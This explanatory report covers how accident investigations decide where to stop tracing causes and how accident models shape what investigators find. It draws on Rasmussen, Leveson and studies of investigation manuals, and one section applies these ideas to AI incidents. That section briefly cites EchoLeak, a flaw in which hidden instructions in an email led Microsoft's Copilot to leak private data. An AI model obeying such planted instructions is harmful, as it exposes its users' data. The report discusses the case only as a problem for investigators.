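# Stop rules and "what you look for is what you find" in accident investigation

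## What an accident investigation does and where its limits are set

An accident investigation is an inquiry into how and why an accident happened and how to prevent another. Companies investigate accidents on their own sites, regulators and police forces run separate inquiries, and some countries have permanent investigation boards for industries such as aviation. The practice originally dealt with machines and their operators. Developers and regulators are now starting to apply it to failures of AI systems.

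Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, distinguish "investigation" from "analysis", although many people use the words interchangeably. Analysis is the step in which a team explains what happened from the data it has. An investigation runs from planning and staffing through to checking whether the recommendations worked. The difference matters here because people make choices at every step of an investigation, and several of those choices can exclude causes before analysis begins.

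### Commission and team

An accident investigation usually begins because someone in authority orders it or a standing procedure triggers it, according to ESReDA's *Guidelines for Safety Investigations of Accidents* (2009), a handbook from a European association of industrial firms and research bodies. The commissioning body, which orders the inquiry, pays for it and receives the report, first has to decide how much of an inquiry the event deserves. *Methods for accident investigation* (Sklet, 2002) describes one common scheme in which a supervisor looks into every incident, a problem-solving group takes the serious or recurring ones, and an independent commission investigates only the rare cases where the loss is, or could have been, very high. A supervisor can get a guardrail repaired but would find it much harder to question the company's investment plan.

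The commissioning body then writes the terms of reference, which set what the team must answer, what it may examine, how long it has and who will read the result. According to ESReDA, this document comes under pressure from companies that want to protect their reputation and limit their liability, and from politicians who want to satisfy the main parties without blame reaching senior figures. The limits also depend on whether the inquiry aims at learning, prosecution or compensation. According to Sklet, a company should trace causes back to failures in its own management systems, because it has the authority to change those, while a supervisory authority or government commission should also ask whether regulation failed. Both are reasonable places to stop, but someone who reads only the company's report will learn little about the regulator. ESReDA advises against framing an investigation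 too strictly, because investigators tend to limit themselves anyway.

Investigators from the plant know how the work is really done, which outsiders have to learn, but they have the least authority to ask questions beyond the plant. ESReDA warns that causes outside the investigators' own organisation can stay hidden for this reason. The team's skills also limit what it finds. Most industrial investigators are engineers or managers, and few have training in the human and social sciences. The inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 and the Texas City refinery explosion in 2005 brought in specialists in these fields to judge whether organisational conditions had contributed. Even a well-chosen team may not control what the public reads, since the commissioning body can screen the findings before release.

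### Evidence and reconstruction

Some evidence is soon lost, so the team has to decide early what to secure. Wreckage, recorder data and witnesses mostly show what happened and how. To learn why managers decided as they did, investigators need memos, maintenance records, strategy papers and interviews with people who were not at the site. If they don't ask for these, they will have no evidence to support a later suspicion about staffing or budgets.

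Investigators' expectations influence what evidence they collect. ESReDA lists preconceived notions and attachment to first observations among the usual errors of this phase, yet it also states, as a working principle, "You can only find what you are looking for." Investigators draw hypotheses from earlier experience, and the team uses them to decide where to look. The evidence can then rule out a hypothesis that somebody has raised, but it is much less help with one that nobody thought of.

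Next the team puts the events in order and must choose where the timeline begins. A timeline that starts with the first alarm will consist largely of what operators did in the next few minutes. The sociologist Barry Turner argued that accidents follow an incubation period, during which people miss warning signs or fail to act on them, and a timeline that covers this period may reach back years. Reconstruction also turns an operator's decisions into a neat sequence that the operator never saw, and ESReDA tells investigators to find out why each action seemed reasonable at the time. Where the facts support more than one sequence, a team may leave several open, though the wish for consensus discourages this.

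### Causal analysis

Investigators commonly call something a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. Sklet takes this definition from the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, and lawyers know it as the but-for test. Suppose a man trips over a bag in a dark hallway and breaks his wrist. The bag is a cause by this definition, and so are the dead light bulb, the phone that rang in the next room, the shop that had sold out of bulbs on Saturday and his decision to rent that flat. Each of these has but-for causes of its own, so the list can be extended indefinitely. The definition also does not rank the causes, since removing any one of them would have prevented the injury.

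Selecting causes requires some principle. Hopkins identified three at work in the inquiry into the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia: selecting the causes that suit one's own interest, those that are easiest to control, or those that create legal liability.

The but-for test can also be too strict. Suppose a company cuts maintenance at forty plants and only one of them has an accident. The cut made an accident more likely at every plant, but no one can show that this one would have been safe with the old budget. ESReDA reports this kind of objection to remote factors: they are present in normal operation as well as before accidents, many systems share them, and a team finds more of them the longer it searches. It proposes relaxing strict causality for such factors and relying on expert judgement, but concedes that nobody can check that judgement with a simulation, as they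 could a judgement about a failed valve.

Two sets of assumptions narrow the list of causes in practice. An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and how causes combine. Scope is the kinds of factor that an investigation will consider as causes, such as equipment, people, management or regulation. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009), a study of investigation manuals, examines the two separately, which makes sense because investigations can share one and differ in the other. Suppose two teams investigate a forklift truck that ran into a storage rack, and both think of an accident as a chain in which each event causes the next. One team counts only equipment and front-line staff as causes, so it stops at a worn brake and a missed inspection. The other carries on to the manager who halved the number of inspectors. Two teams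 could also both include management but use different models, with one treating it as the first link in a chain and the other as part of a loop in which delivery targets and drivers' shortcuts reinforce each other.

Safety researchers often sort accident models into three families, which Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Accident Analysis Models and Methods*, set out for practitioners.

Sequential models treat an accident as a series of events starting from a root cause whose removal would prevent a repeat. The Five Whys method, in which the investigator keeps asking why the previous event happened, uses this kind of model.

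Latent-condition models, also called epidemiological models, also include weaknesses that lie dormant in an organisation until they combine with a front-line error and get past the defences. The best known is James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each defence is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Systemic models explain an accident by how the parts of a system interact. People and machines can each perform acceptably by local standards and still create a danger that nobody corrects. On this view, removing one root cause will not prevent a recurrence, and the remedy has to address weaknesses across the whole system.

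An investigation's accident model and its scope are logically separate, but they tend to be correlated. Underwood and Waterson suggest that a sequential method may be enough for examining a single component or operator, and recommend the other two families of methods when the investigation covers the organisation and possibly the regulator. They add that systemic methods appear to need more resources and expertise. A team with three weeks and no specialist will probably choose a sequential method and end up with a narrow scope, although a sequential method can follow a chain of causes as far as a ministry. Hollnagel and Speziali doubt that anyone can start with a fully open mind, and advise investigators to know what their method assumes.

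The scope of an investigation can be described by the levels it covers. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, divided the control of a hazardous process into levels, from the work itself up through staff, management and company to regulators and government. A shorter version has three levels: micro (equipment and staff), meso (company and management) and macro (regulators and government). In the forklift case, the brake is at the micro level, the cut in inspectors is at the meso level, and a weak legal rule on vehicle inspections would be at the macro level.

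### Recommendations and follow-up

Ideally, remedies follow directly from the causes found. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) calls this an ideal because earlier research had already identified cognitive and political biases that lead investigators away from it. A recommendation needs somebody with the power to carry it out, so the remedies available can influence which causes investigators emphasise. ESReDA describes investigators who emphasise the causes for which their own organisation already has a remedy. The safety writer Trevor Kletz preferred to drop the word "cause" and talk about what might have prevented the accident, which at least makes the choice explicit.

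Follow-up means checking that the organisation made the changes and that they worked. Hollnagel and Speziali observe that most methods focus on explaining the accident and cover little or none of the rest of the investigation. Investigators take the lessons of one inquiry into the next, so without follow-up, an untested partial explanation becomes part of what they expect to find.

### When the failed system is an AI

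The stages stay the same when a language model or an AI agent fails, but the evidence changes, and so does who has it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser.

With ordinary software, an engineer can replay the input, get the same bad output and find the faulty code. Microsoft (2026), in *Incident response for AI*, warns that an AI model given the same prompt tomorrow may produce something different, so one rerun can't show whether the failure would have happened without a suspected factor. Investigators have to run the case many times with the factor and many times without it, and compare how often the failure occurs. To do this, they need the exact model version, its settings and the complete inputs of the original run. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers and deployers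 to record this information and make it available. Microsoft expects some investigations to narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts, describes agent failures as trajectories that build up over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory. Because an agent combines tools and data as it runs, the conditions behind a failure may never have existed during testing, and some may vanish when the run ends. The main evidence is therefore the trace, the stored record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and visible reasoning. Ezell and colleagues point out that the visible reasoning does not always match how the model reached its output. A trace also contains little about why a company trained or released the system as it did, so a team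 that has only the trace will mostly find causes at the micro level.

An outside team often lacks even that, because developers and deployers hold the traces. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw reported in 2025 that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant give away private data. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or had recognised them and complied anyway.

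Records also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the EU has deferred this requirement to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the six months may end before anyone recognises an attack planted in small steps.

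The developer, deployer and user of an AI system are often separate organisations. One company trains the model, another builds it into a product, and a customer's employee gives the instruction and grants the permissions. Each has part of the record. When a user delegates to an agent and that agent delegates to another, the fault may lie in the original request, the input data, a tool or the messages between agents. If every company traces causes only as far as its own management systems, nobody may investigate what went wrong between the companies.

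Two claims about these limits can be tested. Rasmussen argued in 1990 that investigators stop tracing causes back when certain practical conditions, or stop rules, are met, and that they usually leave these rules unstated. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel argued in 2009 that the accident model investigators start with shapes the causes they report, so that what you look for is what you find.

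## Why the search for causes has no natural end

Rasmussen set out his argument about stop rules in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990). His group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark had started out designing control systems for hazardous plants, then turned to studying operators, and later managers, after comparing its designs with accident records. In an earlier paper, *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents* (1984), Leplat and Rasmussen wrote that where to stop is a matter of practical judgement that depends on the purpose of the analysis. They noted that if a part fails and a mechanic can easily replace it, analysts usually name the failed part as the cause and look no further. The 1990 paper explains why investigators have nothing firmer than practical judgement to rely on.

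### From a continuous flow to a list of causes

In a chemical plant, temperatures, pressures and flows change continuously and affect one another. An engineer can describe these changes with equations that don't identify anything as a cause. To say that one thing caused another, an investigator first has to divide the changes into separate events, such as "the valve stuck" and "the tank overheated". The laws of physics don't determine where to divide them, and one investigator may see a single event where another sees ten.

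According to Rasmussen, people recognise an event by its resemblance to a typical example, not by checking it against a definition. He compared this to recognising a cup, which everyone can do, although it is hard to list attributes that fit every cup but no bowl or vase. Investigators likewise recognise a "pump failure" or an "operator error" because it resembles others they have seen. A team of mechanical engineers may know a dozen kinds of pump failure but only one or two kinds of staffing problem, and it will divide an accident into events that fit the kinds it knows.

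His main example, the statement that a short circuit caused a house fire, came from the philosopher Mackie (1965), who asked in *Causes and Conditions* what fire experts mean when they say this. They can't mean that the short circuit was necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove would also have started one. They also can't mean that it was sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie answered that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire, and that no other sufficient set was present that day.

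Let A be the short circuit, X the other conditions in the set, and Y all the other ways the fire could have started. The house catches fire if and only if (A and X) or Y holds, and neither A nor X is enough by itself. Like the but-for test, the formula does not rank A above X, so something else must explain why the experts name the short circuit and not the missing sprinkler.

Mackie also considers the background assumed in a causal question, which he calls the causal field. "What causes influenza?" is incomplete because it leaves out which people are meant. The virus is part of the answer if the question is about people in general, but if it is about people who have all been exposed to the virus, the answer has to be whatever makes some of them ill and not others.

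Rasmussen argued that the audience determines what an accident explanation can take for granted. If a short circuit starts a house fire where most houses are wooden and have exposed wiring, people will accept the short circuit as an explanation straight away. Where most houses are brick, they will want to know why the fuse didn't blow and how the fire spread from the wire to the building. The investigator then has to break the story into smaller steps until each one is familiar to the audience. Investigators leave out whatever the audience considers normal. Logic can't settle a disagreement over whether an explanation is sufficient, because anyone who is unconvinced can think of a short circuit that didn't start a fire. Two investigators who agree on every fact can therefore give different explanations to different audiences, and each explanation can be complete for its audience.

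### Three practical reasons to stop

If every cause has causes of its own, and an explanation is only ever complete for somebody, then the search has to end for a practical reason. Rasmussen listed three:

- **Missing information.** The investigator can't follow the trail any further and accepts the last known event as the cause.
- **A familiar event.** The investigator reaches something abnormal, but of a well-known kind, that seems a reasonable explanation of what followed.
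- **An available cure.** The investigator reaches something for which a remedy is known.

He compared investigating an accident to checking a maths problem. A student with a list of answers knows when to stop looking for mistakes, but an accident investigator has no such list and so stops for one of these reasons, usually without saying which.

Missing information is easy to overlook in a finished report. If an investigation ends at an operator's mistake because nobody kept the planning memos, the report may look just as it would if the investigators had read the memos and found nothing in them. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) cites Rasmussen's suggestion that operators are so often named as the cause because it is difficult to continue the backward search "through" a human. An investigator can cut open a cracked pipe and look at the metal, but explaining a person's action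 requires finding out what that person knew, wanted and was used to doing, and much of this leaves no record.

One kind of familiar event, a broken rule, can almost always be found. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen pointed out that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, because whoever wrote a rule had a single task in mind and the workers have several under way at once. Civil servants who want to disrupt an office without walking out do so by obeying every instruction. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find somebody close to the event who broke a formal rule by doing what everyone normally does. The violation is abnormal on paper, and any reader will recognise it. Rasmussen was not surprised that accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases. If he was right, the percentage partly reflects where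 the reviewers stopped.

The idea of choosing causes by what people can fix is older than safety research. In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, a chapter of his 1957 book on historical explanation, the philosopher William Dray discusses R. G. Collingwood's view that in one common use of the word, the cause of a thing is the "handle" by which people can control it. People say that a boat sank because it was overloaded, not because of the density of water, since they can control the load. The cause therefore depends on who is asking, because different people control different things. A draft NASA procedure that Leveson cites applied much the same idea when it defined the root cause of a mishap as the first action or omission in the chain that policy, practice, procedure or individual compliance could have controlled.

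### How the aim changes the rule

Rasmussen distinguished three aims an investigation can have: to explain the accident, to assign blame, or to improve the system. Each aim has its own stop rule.

Investigators who want an explanation trace causes back until they reach something familiar. They will accept a broken component as the cause if components of that type break now and then. But if the failure of one cheap component could destroy the whole plant, they will probably go on to ask why the designer chose it.

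Investigators who want to assign blame look for a person who made an error while having what Rasmussen called "power of control" over their own acts. The law does not normally count people as in control if somebody physically forced them or they were having an epileptic seizure. Rasmussen wanted to extend this exception to psychological conditions. An operator who faces an unfamiliar emergency falls back on habits from ordinary work, and planners and managers decided what that work would be. They made those decisions deliberately, often with time to think, so they may well have had more power of control than the operator, who had perhaps two minutes to respond to a panel full of alarms.

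Yet their decisions tend to drop out of the analysis, even when nobody tries to hide them. Rasmussen gave two reasons for this. First, combining two posts or postponing a training course is a normal event, and people who list the causes of an accident list the abnormal ones. Second, such a decision lies on a side branch. It set the conditions under which the operator acted but was not part of the sequence of events on the day. *Event analysis and the problem of causality* (Rasmussen, 1991), a paper from a 1988 workshop, therefore describes reliance on a pragmatic stop rule as an ethical and legal problem as well as a theoretical one.

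Courts have sometimes been frank about their own stop rule. Judge William Andrews dissented in *Palsgraf*, a 1928 New York case about how far a railway's liability for an accident extended. In a passage quoted in H2O's *Proximate Causation*, part of an open law casebook, he wrote that the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point". He gave convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice as the reasons, and called the result practical politics rather than logic.

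Investigators who want to improve the system can stop when they know an effective cure. The cure doesn't have to act on anything people would call a root cause, and it may act on something normal. An investigation with this aim therefore has to describe ordinary work, which explanatory accounts mostly leave out, as well as what went wrong.

In an example from Leplat and Rasmussen, a lorry driver's usual vehicle has broken down, so he takes a replacement with bad brakes. The lorry is overloaded, and road works force him onto a detour with a steep slope. He loses control, hits a wall and is severely injured. Somebody who only wanted an explanation could stop at the brakes. Leplat and Rasmussen instead went through their whole diagram of the accident and asked at each point what anyone could change. They set the slope aside, because flattening one hill would prevent few other accidents. For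 the overloading, an alarm or an easily readable weight gauge might help. Telling the driver to think harder about loads and slopes probably would not, because skilled drivers work mostly by habit, without that kind of reasoning. Company decisions about schedules, pay and supervision were more promising targets, because people do think about those decisions when they make them.

This method has no obvious end either. As Leplat and Rasmussen admitted, anyone can think of many changes that would have prevented a single accident. Their solution was to lay the diagrams of many similar accidents over one another and keep the changes that would have helped repeatedly. This works only if the analysts trace the causes of every accident back to the same stage, so they have to agree on a stop rule beforehand.

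### The argument as a search through a graph

Rasmussen made his argument in prose. The formal version below, including its notation and procedure, is new to this report. It is meant to separate what depends on the accident from what depends on the investigator.

Draw each event or condition as a point, and draw an arrow from X to Y if X is a but-for cause of Y. Leplat and Rasmussen used the same kind of arrow in their diagrams. The accident is the last point, and the search runs backward from it:

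1. Make a list of the accident's immediate causes.
2. Take one cause, n, off the list and check three conditions. I(n): the investigator has no information about what led to n. F(n): n is abnormal, and familiar enough for the investigator and the audience to accept it as an explanation. C(n): the investigator knows a cure that acts on n.
3. If any of the three conditions holds, report n as a cause and go no further back from it. If none holds, add to the list those causes of n that seem to need explaining.
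4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Every point in the graph has arrows leading into it from its causes, so the search would never end without the three conditions. Whether an arrow belongs in the graph is a question of fact, although the answer may be hard to establish. The conditions, however, depend on which records the investigator can get, what they have seen before and what they have the power to change. Two investigators can therefore search the same graph correctly and report different causes.

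The aim of an investigation decides which stopping condition matters most. If the aim is to explain the accident, the search stops mainly when it reaches a familiar cause. If the aim is improvement, it stops mainly at a cause with a known cure. If the aim is blame, the familiar cause must also be an error by someone who had control over their actions. Missing information can end any of these searches.

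Step 3 also leaves the investigator to choose which causes "seem to need explaining", a choice that is easy to miss. Investigators who pass over normal decisions never check those decisions against the three conditions.

### An invented example: the refund agent

The following case is invented. An online shop uses an AI agent to deal with refund requests. One night the agent refunds 400 orders whose buyers had not asked for their money back. The chain of causes, going backward, is this:

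1. The agent read a test file as a batch of genuine requests.
2. The test file was in the folder for live requests.
3. An engineer had run a test on the live system that afternoon and left the file there.
4. The team had no separate system for testing.
5. The product manager had dropped the test system from the launch plan.
6. The time allowed for the plan had shrunk from eight weeks to three.
7. The company's directors had moved the release date forward to get ahead of the Christmas season.

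Each item is a but-for cause of the one above it. With eight weeks, for example, the product manager would have kept the test system.

The on-call engineer gets an alert at two in the morning and wants the refunds to stop. She finds the file, removes it from the folder and looks no further than cause 2, because a cure was available.

The model's vendor has only the text that the shop sent to the model and the model's replies. The test orders appear in that text among the real ones, with nothing to show how they got there, and the shop's lawyers refuse to hand over anything else. The vendor reports cause 1, that the model mistook test data for real data, and stops there because it has no more information.

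The product manager has to explain the incident to her colleagues. She learns that somebody ran a test on the live system. Engineers know they shouldn't do this, but everyone in the room has seen it happen, so nobody asks for more explanation. She has stopped at cause 3, a familiar event. Her own decision is two steps further back, and she could miss it without being dishonest. Cutting items from a plan that no longer fits the schedule is a normal part of her job, so she doesn't think it needs explaining.

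The regulator can demand the launch plan, so it traces the causes further back. It wants to prevent the same failure at other shops, and it can require companies to test an agent on a separate system before the agent handles customers' money. Under that rule, the product manager could not have launched without the test system. The regulator stops at cause 5 because it has a cure for that cause.

None of the four goes back as far as the release date. Directors often change release dates, and nobody involved has both a reason to question the change and the power to prevent it. If the directors shorten the next plan too, the team will obey the new rule about test systems and cut something else, perhaps the daily check of large refunds.

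Rasmussen made the same point about industry in 1997. Many people, each trying to do their normal work a little more cheaply, gradually create the conditions for an accident, and then an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour sets it off. If a safety measure had prevented that "root cause", another would very likely have released the accident at another time. His diagram of the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987 includes decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetables. Different people made these decisions in different places, each trying to save costs in their own area. They were in no position to see how their decisions combined, although an analyst can see it afterwards.

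The graph simplifies the refund case in two ways. First, it leaves out side branches. For instance, the agent could pay out 400 refunds without anyone's approval, and tracing that back would lead to a different set of decisions. Second, and more seriously, it assumes that all four investigators choose from the same points. According to Rasmussen, their points would differ, because each investigator would first have to divide the night's activity into events. The graph therefore probably understates how much depends on the investigator.

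### Leveson on the choice of events

Leveson accepts Rasmussen's reasons for stopping and adds another, political acceptability. Investigators may settle on a cause because going further would embarrass the organisation or its contractors, much as Hopkins found that self-interest guided the choice of causes at Longford. Leveson also argues that the choice of which events to include is subjective, except for the physical events directly involved in the loss, and that an investigator could always add earlier ones.

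Tracing the causes one step further back can change who appears to be at fault. In 1994 American forces shot down a US Army helicopter over the no-fly zone in Iraq. The official chain of events includes the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the radio frequency required in the zone, which makes them seem partly responsible. According to an independent account that Leveson cites, however, the pilots were following orders, because the American commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from the frequency rule to deal with a different safety problem.

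Stopping early can also leave a hazard in place. In June 1972 a cargo door came open on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables, and the pilot was able to land largely because he had taught himself to steer with the engines. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and settled for a fix to keep handlers from forcing it. But the door could look shut from outside when it wasn't, and the cockpit warning could also fail. Federal investigators and the subcontractor's engineers had recommended design changes. In March 1974 the same failure brought down a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. The American aviation authority ordered changes to every DC-10 only after that crash.

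Even investigators who agree on the events can disagree about what connects them. In 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali in Colombia after the crew had asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. A pilot typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes the request or the keystroke. Leveson lists seven ways of explaining how one led to the other:

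- The pilot changed course without checking the effect on the flight path.
- The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The chart identified Rozo as "R", but the computer needed the full name.
- The computer did not warn the pilot that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest.
- The airline had not trained its crews to deal with duplicate beacon names.
- The company that supplied both the charts and the database had not told airlines about the differences between them.
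- No single international standard covered such databases.

All seven are plausible, and they range from the micro to the macro level. Leveson remarks that the choice among them may depend more on who is choosing than on the accident.

The term "root cause" makes it easy to overlook that the search for causes has no natural end. Peerally et al. (2016), writing about hospitals, object to the name "root cause analysis" because it implies that the search will end at one cause or a small number of them. They think the method too often produces a simple linear story instead of an account of how several causes interact.

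Leveson goes further and partly disagrees with Rasmussen's 1990 emphasis. Her example is the December 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people. The Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without a safety disk in place, so that water leaked into a tank of methyl isocyanate. An investigator could easily go further back. Inserting the disk was the maintenance department's job, the maintenance sheet did not mention it, and the company had abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. But Leveson says the choice of stopping point "is not the real problem". The plant's managers had switched off the refrigeration unit to save money and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. The equipment for neutralising and burning off escaping gas could not have handled a leak of that size, and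 the company had halved the operating and maintenance staff. Leveson argues that even if the disk had been in place that night, something else would have caused a disaster.

If Leveson is right about Bhopal, an investigator could follow the chain of causes from the disk to the boardroom and still misunderstand the accident, because most of what mattered was outside that chain. Rasmussen had come to much the same view by 1997, and Leveson quotes him in support. The stop rule still matters, because investigators who study a whole system have to decide where it ends. At Bhopal, they could stop at the plant, the parent company, the regulators of two countries, or the farm policy behind making such a dangerous chemical in India.

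### Whether one stopping point can be better than another

One could object that if the choice of where to stop is subjective, no inquiry is better than any other, and McDonnell Douglas's account of the Windsor incident was as good as the investigators'.

The objection is mistaken because investigators' choice of which causes to report does not affect whether those causes were real. The cargo door could look shut when it was not, regardless of who investigated or what they wanted. A stopping point can also be judged by how well it serves the investigation's stated aim. If the aim after Windsor was to prevent another floor collapse, stopping at the baggage handler was a poor choice, because the same failure could still happen in other ways. This was evident before the Paris crash, since the federal investigators had already recommended design changes.

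The same reasoning applies to the refund case. Removing the file was the right place to stop at two in the morning, when the aim was to end the refunds. A final report on how to prevent a repeat would need to go further, because the next test will put another file in the same folder. If the aim were blame, stopping at the engineer who ran the test would also be hard to defend, because she had nowhere else to test and so had limited power of control.

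Readers can judge where an investigation stopped only if they know its stop rule as well as its aim. A report that only names a cause does not explain why the search ended there, and each possible reason calls for a different check. If information ran out, somebody with more access should try to get the missing records. If the investigators stopped at a familiar event, the check is how often that event happens on days without an accident. If they stopped at an available cure, the check is whether it would also block the other routes to the same outcome. Stated rules also allow investigations to be compared. A count of causes across a hundred reports will be misleading if half the reports stopped at the operator and half went on to the company.

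This answer to the objection has limits. A commissioning body can choose an aim narrow enough to make a convenient stopping point look correct. For example, an inquiry that only has to establish which employee broke procedure can stop once it has named one. Stating the aim at least lets outsiders object to it. A stated stop rule also doesn't help with causes the investigators never considered, since it describes only where they ended their search.

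Leveson's remedy for that second problem is a better accident model. She has called for a "less subjective" understanding of why accidents occur, and she wants a model that prompts investigators to look at every technical and social level. Such a model would probably help investigators find a good deal that they now miss, but they would still have to decide when to stop looking. For Cali, she says, preventing future accidents requires identifying all seven explanations on her list. Even then, an investigator could ask why no international body had set a standard for navigation databases, or why the charts and the database from one supplier used different names for the same beacon.

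## What investigation manuals and AI incident rules tell people to look for

Leveson's remedy depends on which accident model investigators use, and many organisations supply one in an investigation manual. A manual specifies the steps to take, the factors to consider and often the kind of diagram to draw. Its writer therefore makes in advance, for all investigators, some of the choices that Rasmussen described them making case by case.

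### How the 2009 study read eight manuals

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals for *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, part of a Swedish research project that began in 2006. In each manual, they looked for the accident model, the scope and what they called the system of investigation, meaning all the activities that make up an investigation.

A manual can contain an accident model without stating it, so readers may have to infer the model from the instructions. For example, the Swedish nuclear industry has used the MTO method (for man, technology and organisation) since the 1990s. As Hollnagel and Speziali describe it, investigators draw the events in order as a row of blocks and attach possible causes to each block vertically. They then compare the events with normal practice and ask which barriers failed or were missing. The diagram implies that an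 accident is a sequence of events and that other weaknesses contribute to events in that sequence.

Hollnagel and Speziali classify this as a complex linear model. It is linear because influence runs one way, towards the accident, and complex because several lines of events and dormant weaknesses can combine. Reason's Swiss cheese model is the same type, so "complex linear" is roughly another name for the latent-condition family. All eight manuals used models of this type.

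In the forklift case, an investigator with an MTO diagram could write both "high delivery target" and "drivers take shortcuts" under the collision. But if managers had raised the target because the shortcuts let drivers meet the old one, the investigator would also need an arrow from the shortcuts back to the target, and the diagram has no natural place for it. The investigator would probably report two separate causes and recommend a remedy for each.

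The manuals had a fairly wide scope, generally covering human, technical, organisational and informational factors. *Olycksutredning och sedan* ("Accident investigation, and then?"), a later report on the same project by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012), called the approach modern and broad. Investigators first ask what chance people had of acting correctly, then how the conditions that limited that chance came about, for instance through decisions higher up in the organisation. This takes them past the operator to the meso level. It is less certain to take them to the macro level, because someone filling in a box marked "organisation" will usually think of their own, even though a regulator is an organisation too.

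The manuals and policy documents gave strong support for analysis and report writing, but weaker and more varied support for designing, carrying out and following up remedies.

The study drew two principles from this material, that what you look for is what you find and that organisations typically treat the causes they find as specific problems to fix. Accident Evolution and Barrier Analysis, a method Hollnagel and Speziali reviewed separately, shows how a form can produce both effects. Its chart has one column of boxes for human errors and one for technical failures, and between the boxes the investigator marks barriers that could have stopped the accident. The chart has no place to record what went normally. Hollnagel and Speziali concluded that in practice the method can only lead to recommendations for strengthening barriers.

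### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "what you look for is what you find" is older than the 2009 study. Hollnagel and Speziali used it in January 2008, citing Hollnagel's 2008 chapter *Investigations as an impediment to learning*. Rollenhagen, a co-author of the 2009 study, also credits Hollnagel with the phrase in a paper on safety management written with Reiman. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, cite both the same chapter and Rasmussen's 1990 paper. In their view, because nothing in the accident determines where the search must stop, investigators' assumptions have a large influence on which causes they emphasise.

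In a cautiously worded 2009 passage, Hollnagel wrote that people's assumptions about what they will see determine "to a large extent" what they find. Some software engineers encountered the passage through *Myth* (jallspaw, 2015), a note on the code-sharing site GitHub that makes a much stronger claim. In it, jallspaw argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them, by choosing where to start and stop asking questions: "We've 'found' a root cause when we stop looking."

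The stronger version doesn't fit the DC-10, whose cargo door was faulty no matter who investigated it. Hollnagel's wording allows for such facts and for evidence that surprises investigators. The note also blurs the difference between a stop rule, which ends a search, and an accident model, which influences where investigators look.

Investigators can't easily correct for a model they don't know they are using. Hollnagel and Macleod, writing for IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, observe that the models behind investigation methods are rarely visible or explicitly recognised. They add that many other things can constrain an investigation, even when those in charge have promised to look into everything.

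### Why the methods are old

The manuals may be similar because investigation methods change slowly. Hollnagel and Speziali wrote in their summary that methods typically lag behind technology by 20 years or more, but in their conclusion they put the lag at "as much as a decade or two".

Their evidence is historical, and neither figure is a measurement. Many methods still in use in 2008 originated in the 1960s, when engineers developed techniques such as the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an unwanted event. Methods that dealt seriously with human factors spread after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, and concern with organisations followed Chernobyl in 1986. Their explanation is that organisations replace a method only once it has plainly failed to explain a new kind of accident.

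However, if what you look for is what you find, a method may never clearly fail. A team that looks for a broken barrier will usually find one, and its report will seem complete. Reiman and Rollenhagen similarly argue that major accidents ought to prove some theories of safety wrong, but that people often explain the accident afterwards in a way that fits the theory they already had. The lag could therefore be longer than Hollnagel and Speziali thought, at least where accidents are rare and no one checks whether the remedies worked.

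To decide which methods had fallen behind, they sorted nine of them by the systems they suit, using two properties adapted from the sociologist Charles Perrow:

- **Coupling** is how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one place spreads quickly and there is little slack to absorb it.
- **Tractability** is how easily someone can describe the system. A tractable system works on known principles, needs only a simple description and does not change while someone is describing it. Their examples are a post office, which is tractable, and a hospital emergency department, which is not.

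Four methods, including root cause analysis, suited loosely coupled, tractable systems. Three, including the Swiss cheese model and MTO, suited tightly coupled, tractable systems. Only two, Leveson's STAMP and FRAM, suited systems that were tightly coupled and intractable, meaning hard to describe. STAMP treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. Investigators use FRAM to look for unexpected combinations of normal variations in performance.

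Hollnagel created FRAM, so he was partly judging his own work, and the survey's placement of the methods rests on argument rather than trials. But the survey does not recommend FRAM for every investigation. It describes both systemic methods as demanding, and the Swedish inspectorate's foreword notes that most incidents the nuclear industry investigates are simple enough for less powerful methods.

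### What a study of manuals cannot show

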